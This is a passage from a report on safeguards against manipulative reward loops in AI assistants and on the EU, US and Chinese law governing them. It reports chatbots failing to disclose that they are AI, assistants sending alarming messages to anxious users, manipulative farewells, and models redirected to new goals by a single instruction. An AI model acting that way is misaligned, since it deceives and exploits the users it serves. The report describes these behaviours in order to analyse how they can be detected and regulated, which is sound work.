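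Averages also don't reveal targeting, such as when an assistant sends alarming messages only to users who frighten easily. A developer could detect this by borrowing Jiang and colleagues' method, giving the assistant pairs of user histories that are identical except for signs of anxiety and comparing the messages it sends. If the assistant were targeting anxious users, only the histories with those signs would lead to alarming messages, even if the average barely changed.

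### Telling users and letting them set limits

Developers can address hidden influence by telling users why they receive rewards. A notice in the settings is easy to forget, so the app could show an explanation with each reward. For example, it could tell a user that it offers praise at this time of day because the user has tended to check more claims afterwards. The developer could compare users who see the explanation with users who don't, to find out how much of the reward's effect depends on users not knowing why it is given.

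The app itself should carry important disclosures, because chatbots don't make them reliably. Across the 26 models in *EUDAIMONIA*, chatbots failed to make clear that they were AI in 63 per cent of checks where users seemed to treat them as a person. Even disclosure that works has limits, because some people in Shi and colleagues' study recognised manipulation and accepted it anyway.

There is better evidence for letting users set their own limits, which reduced use in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment. A user of the claim-checking assistant might choose ten minutes a day and no rewards after ten at night. Some people will never set a limit, and the smoking trial suggests that many would decline a stricter commitment, so the developer also needs sensible defaults.

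### Breaks and exits

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, ChatGPT displays a question about whether it is a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. The announcement contains no data on whether people stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive browsing shows how interruptions could help. If a user continues to the next item on impulse with probability 0.9, she sees an average of 0.9/0.1 = 9 items after losing interest. Suppose that one time in ten when she would have continued, an interruption lets her reconsider and she stops. The probability of continuing falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average number of unwanted items falls to 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. But a reminder that appears once an hour interrupts far less often, and people may learn to dismiss it without thinking.

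Chalkidis and Søgaard expect people who are dependent on a chatbot to ignore such reminders, as many smokers ignore health warnings. They propose fixed quotas, after which the system would stop responding, at least for the most vulnerable users. Free chatbot plans already limit use, though for financial reasons. A quota could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, and people could switch to another chatbot. The researchers also doubt that companies would adopt measures that reduce use of their products unless regulation required it.

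Letting users leave easily is simpler and has direct experimental support, since people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment left soonest after a plain farewell. The developer of the claim-checking assistant could write a fixed farewell and have the app show it whenever a user says she is leaving, so that no learning system chooses the words. The app should also stay silent afterwards, because a notification the next morning about a doubtful post would serve the same purpose as a cliffhanger in the farewell.

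### Rewards that fade

Rewards meant to build a habit should eventually stop. A developer might have the product praise every check in the first fortnight, half of them in the second and a quarter in the third. This gives the user time to find her own reasons for checking. But it also puts her on something close to a variable ratio schedule, which could make her check more persistently without making her care more about the truth.

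Announcing an end date at the start would reduce that risk, because she would know that no badge was coming. The developer has to build the end date into the app as a fixed rule, because a system trained to increase checks would otherwise keep offering rewards for as long as they worked.

Since the evidence that habits outlast rewards is weak, the developer should also run follow-up trials. It could make them routine by keeping a small random group of users without rewards. It should decide in advance what result would lead it to withdraw the rewards, because otherwise it could keep postponing the decision in the hope of better results. It should also report results for vulnerable users separately.

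### The assistant with its safeguards, and a later owner

Applied together, these measures would make the claim-checking assistant considerably safer, but each leaves something uncovered:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward from days without badges | Checking only for badges | Users check trivial claims, or the app accepts wrong answers |
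| Tests with paired user histories | Alarming messages for anxious users | The assistant exploits a weakness nobody tested |
| An explanation with each reward | Hidden influence | Users understand the reward but still can't resist it |
| Limits that users set | Late-night checking | The people who most need a limit don't set one |
| A fixed farewell and no notifications | Delayed exits | Habit brings users back anyway |
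| An end date and later follow-up | Dependence on rewards | Checking stops when the rewards do |

All of these safeguards also depend on the developer's continued good intentions, and a company can change owners, as Dopamine Labs did when Thrive Global bought it. A new owner of the claim-checking assistant would acquire a record of which words motivate each user and at what time of day. The owner could keep the same friendly messages but reward people for checking only one party's claims, or for buying something.

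The change might take very little work. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a single sentence of instructions redirected most of the models. A model that resists such instructions, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, offers some protection, but the new owner could replace it. Switching off the safeguards would be just as easy, since the company that benefits from removing them would control the software.

The original developer can make misuse harder before it sells the app. It could store each user's response history only on the user's phone, delete it when the rewards end, and have the app pause rewards whenever the goal changes until the user agrees to the new one. A buyer with full control of the code could remove the consent screen in the next update, but it would have to learn each user's weaknesses from the beginning because it couldn't recover a history the developer had never collected.

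## What the law forbids and what regulators are doing

A new owner could remove every safeguard from the claim-checking assistant but would still have to obey the law. Few laws mention reward loops, so the assistant's legal position depends on whether a rule covers harm, deception or particular design features.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans have applied since February 2025 and the official guidance on them isn't binding.

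The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out several conditions for each ban, which applies only to systems that meet all of them.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission includes techniques that a system learned by itself, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded them, even though "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended the manipulation. It excuses incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. A technique can count as subliminal if the person doesn't know how it works or how it affects their decisions. The hidden version of the assistant might therefore qualify, since the user sees the praise but doesn't know why it comes when it does.

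The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. Well-timed praise that doubles a user's chance of checking another claim plainly changes her behaviour, but it is much less clear that she can no longer make an informed decision. Authorities normally consider the average person in the targeted group, though they can consider one individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. Otherwise, an assistant that alarmed only its most easily frightened users might escape the prohibition.

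Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the act's official preamble, describes this as a sufficiently important adverse impact on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The guidelines add that severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability all matter. The Commission's examples include several reward loops and well-meant systems:

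| System | Banned? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A game that gives each child personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play | Yes | It exploits children's weak self-control and seriously harms them |
| A toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges | Yes | Children are likely to get hurt |
| A well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some into dangerous exercise | Yes, even if the provider never intended it | The provider failed to prevent foreseeable harm |
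| A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | Lasting health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort |
| A language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly and with consent | No | Users make a free and informed choice |

The Commission describes the game as using "dopamine-like loops", but the ban depends on the harm to children, not on any effect on dopamine. The smoking example shows that a good outcome can keep a hidden method outside the ban. By the same reasoning, a hidden claim-checker that left its users better informed and otherwise unharmed would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a), although Susser and colleagues would say that secrecy wrongs people even when it benefits them.

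The harm condition creates another gap, because the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant, even when many people are affected. A reward loop that nudged ten million people slightly towards one party might change the result of an election and still fall outside the ban.

A breach of Article 5(1)(b) is easier to prove in one respect, because authorities don't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. But the article still requires significant harm, and it covers only the vulnerabilities it lists. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. An assistant that saved its praise for 11 p.m., when a lonely user responds most, could therefore breach only Article 5(1)(a).

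### Addictive design in Europe

The AI Act leaves other European laws in force, and some of them regulate design features directly. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being.

Its first major test of a reward loop involved TikTok Lite, an app that gave people in France and Spain points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 because it suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without properly assessing the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok withdrew the rewards and promised not to bring them back in the EU, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding. A platform of that size would need to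 assess the same kind of risk before adding the claim-checking assistant, however good the assistant's purpose.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app breached the act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It thought TikTok's screen-time tools did too little because users could easily dismiss them. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it.

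Official guidance is more specific for children. *Digital Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes recommendations to switch off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default, remove persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, and put safeguards around built-in chatbots. The recommendation on streaks would apply to a 13-year-old using a fact-checking app, even if a 40-day streak had made her better informed.

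The Commission now wants rules of this kind for consumers generally. On 11 November 2026 it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

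Article 17 of the proposal concerns features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would have to let users disable features whose makers designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that they would. The claim-checking assistant might therefore need an off switch for its streaks even if it explained every reward and caused nobody significant harm. Its rewards already have an off switch, so the developer would need to change little to comply.

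Article 10 would matter more for the hidden version. It would prohibit interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even without significant harm. The proposal also treats the decision to keep using a service as a commercial one, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating someone into staying, even if she never bought anything. A secret reward loop that does good might comply with the AI Act but still breach Article 10.

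Critics think an off switch asks too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered switching addictive features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58 per cent of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She fears that, as with cookie banners, confusing controls will annoy people until politicians weaken the law. She also wants legislators to make clear that offering an off switch doesn't excuse manipulation.

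### American laws and investigations

The United States has no equivalent of these general bans, so regulation depends largely on the states. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

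An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and encouragement of greater engagement, but legislators dropped that provision before the bill passed. It would have applied to the claim-checking assistant's surprise badges, whatever their purpose, if the assistant counted as a companion chatbot. The law as passed covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. An app that only hands out badges would not be covered, but one that chatted warmly with users every evening might be.

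Other states followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen of those states had passed legislation by the end of July. Most of the bills target dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new laws have specific provisions for children. That focus is partly a response to a White House order that discouraged burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety.

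The commission doubts that the law should single out companion chatbots, because people also confide in general-purpose ones. It recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead. It names four features associated with emotional harm, all of which could appear in a well-meant assistant: sycophancy, humanlike design, prolonging conversations and weak ways of ending them.

State attorneys general don't have to wait for such laws, since they already enforce statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 12 June 2026, 42 of them served OpenAI with a subpoena, which Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) describes as the first coordinated multi-state enforcement action against an AI platform. The subpoena requires the company to hand over records on user engagement and retention, advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and sycophancy.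 OpenAI said it would engage constructively. The subpoena doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, but the records could show how the company weighed return visits against the risks of flattery, which outsiders can't learn from its published principles.

Under the federal version of these statutes, which many states resemble, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Disclosure, an off switch and better-informed users would all help the claim-checking assistant pass this test. Deception is judged separately, so the developer might still violate the law despite the good results if it said that praise reflected the quality of a check when the assistant actually timed the praise for the moment the user was most responsive.

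### What juries and judges have decided

Private lawsuits have challenged addictive design more directly. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers argued that the companies had designed the products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. The verdict concerns one person and doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a jury can find that a feed's design, separate from the posts in it, caused injury.

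In the best-known case about a companion chatbot, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to his death.

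Good intentions would give a designer only a limited defence in a negligence case, because the question is whether the designer took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. If a fact-checking app kept an anxious teenager awake with alarming messages, its developer would have to explain why it hadn't tested for that effect. A user who merely felt tricked into becoming better informed would struggle to show any injury.

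### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The rules would forbid providers from designing these services to make users dependent, control them psychologically or replace their social contact. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and watch for signs of extreme emotion or addiction.

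The exit rule would stop the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A claim-checking assistant with a fixed farewell would comply easily. Watching for dependence is harder to reconcile with the advice to collect as little as possible about each user's weaknesses, because a system that can recognise dependent users can also exploit them. The draft also calls for training data that reflect "core socialist values", which would give the state some influence over which claims an assistant treats as true.

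### Objections to regulation, and replies

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against many of these measures for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. She accepts that suicides and other tragedies call for effective rules, but thinks legislators are copying failed social media policies. She wants them to avoid, among other things, age checks for all users, limits on content, time limits set by law, talk of "addiction" and scapegoating sycophancy.

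The most practical of these objections concerns age checks. A law that protects only children gives companies a reason to find out everyone's age, which can mean collecting identity documents from adults. Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps receive a signal without gathering more personal data. Another answer is to apply a design rule, such as requiring an off switch, to everyone, so that nobody has to prove their age.

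But rules for everyone can be criticised as paternalistic, since adults may enjoy streaks and understand their effects. An off switch is a much milder restriction than a ban on surprise rewards. Ambrose praises a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, for letting parents set time limits and disable rewards for their children. Adults who struggle to stop could reasonably want the same controls for themselves, as most participants did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits.

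Free speech protections are a stronger barrier to such regulation in the United States than in Europe. In 2025, a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children, but it blocked the law's requirement to hide like counts from children by default because that rule singled out particular content. A rule against sending any reward after ten at night would probably be easier to defend than one against praising certain opinions. Regulators who want to protect users of a claim-checker would likewise do better to regulate how it rewards people than which answers it may accept.

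Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. A single federal law would solve that problem, but if states gave up their own rules before one passed, users would have less protection in the meantime. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing law already dealt with these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often forbids deceptive design, but says that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments and that the practices have spread. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, trace those practices to business models that depend on engagement, which give companies a reason to invent new practices as soon as regulators list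 the old ones.

The evidence of harm is also thin. Virginia's commission concedes that little evidence shows that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and trials of chatbots have mostly found small average effects. The commission argues for legislation anyway, because some users suffer extreme harm and companies hold much of the information that researchers need. These reasons support mandatory reporting and testing more clearly than they support banning a particular feature. The commission also recommends that legislators review what their laws achieve, which would let them drop rules that don't work.

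Reporting alone may not be enough. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, prefers the approach of European food law, in which legislators define what is safe and public authorities take samples. Outside audits matter especially for chatbots because only the user and the company see a conversation. An auditor with access to the claim-checking assistant could run the paired-history test for alarming messages without relying on the developer's word.

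### When a government runs the loop

Most of these rules assume that a company is trying to make money. A government might instead build a reward loop for the common good, such as an education ministry's app that rewards pupils for checking claims against answers the ministry accepts. Consumer law generally wouldn't apply, because the ministry isn't selling anything, and the Digital Fairness Act would cover only traders.

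The AI Act applies to public bodies, but a ministry, like a company, could escape Article 5 by causing no significant harm to any individual. Public bodies also face weaker penalties. Each member state decides how far it can fine its own authorities, and the maximum fine for EU institutions is €1.5 million. Data protection law and constitutional rights also limit what governments can do, but neither gives clear guidance on how a state may time praise to change its citizens' beliefs.

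Under the Digital Fairness Act as proposed, a company that secretly timed praise to sell running shoes across Europe could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The act would not cover a ministry that used the same software to get people to accept its own answers.
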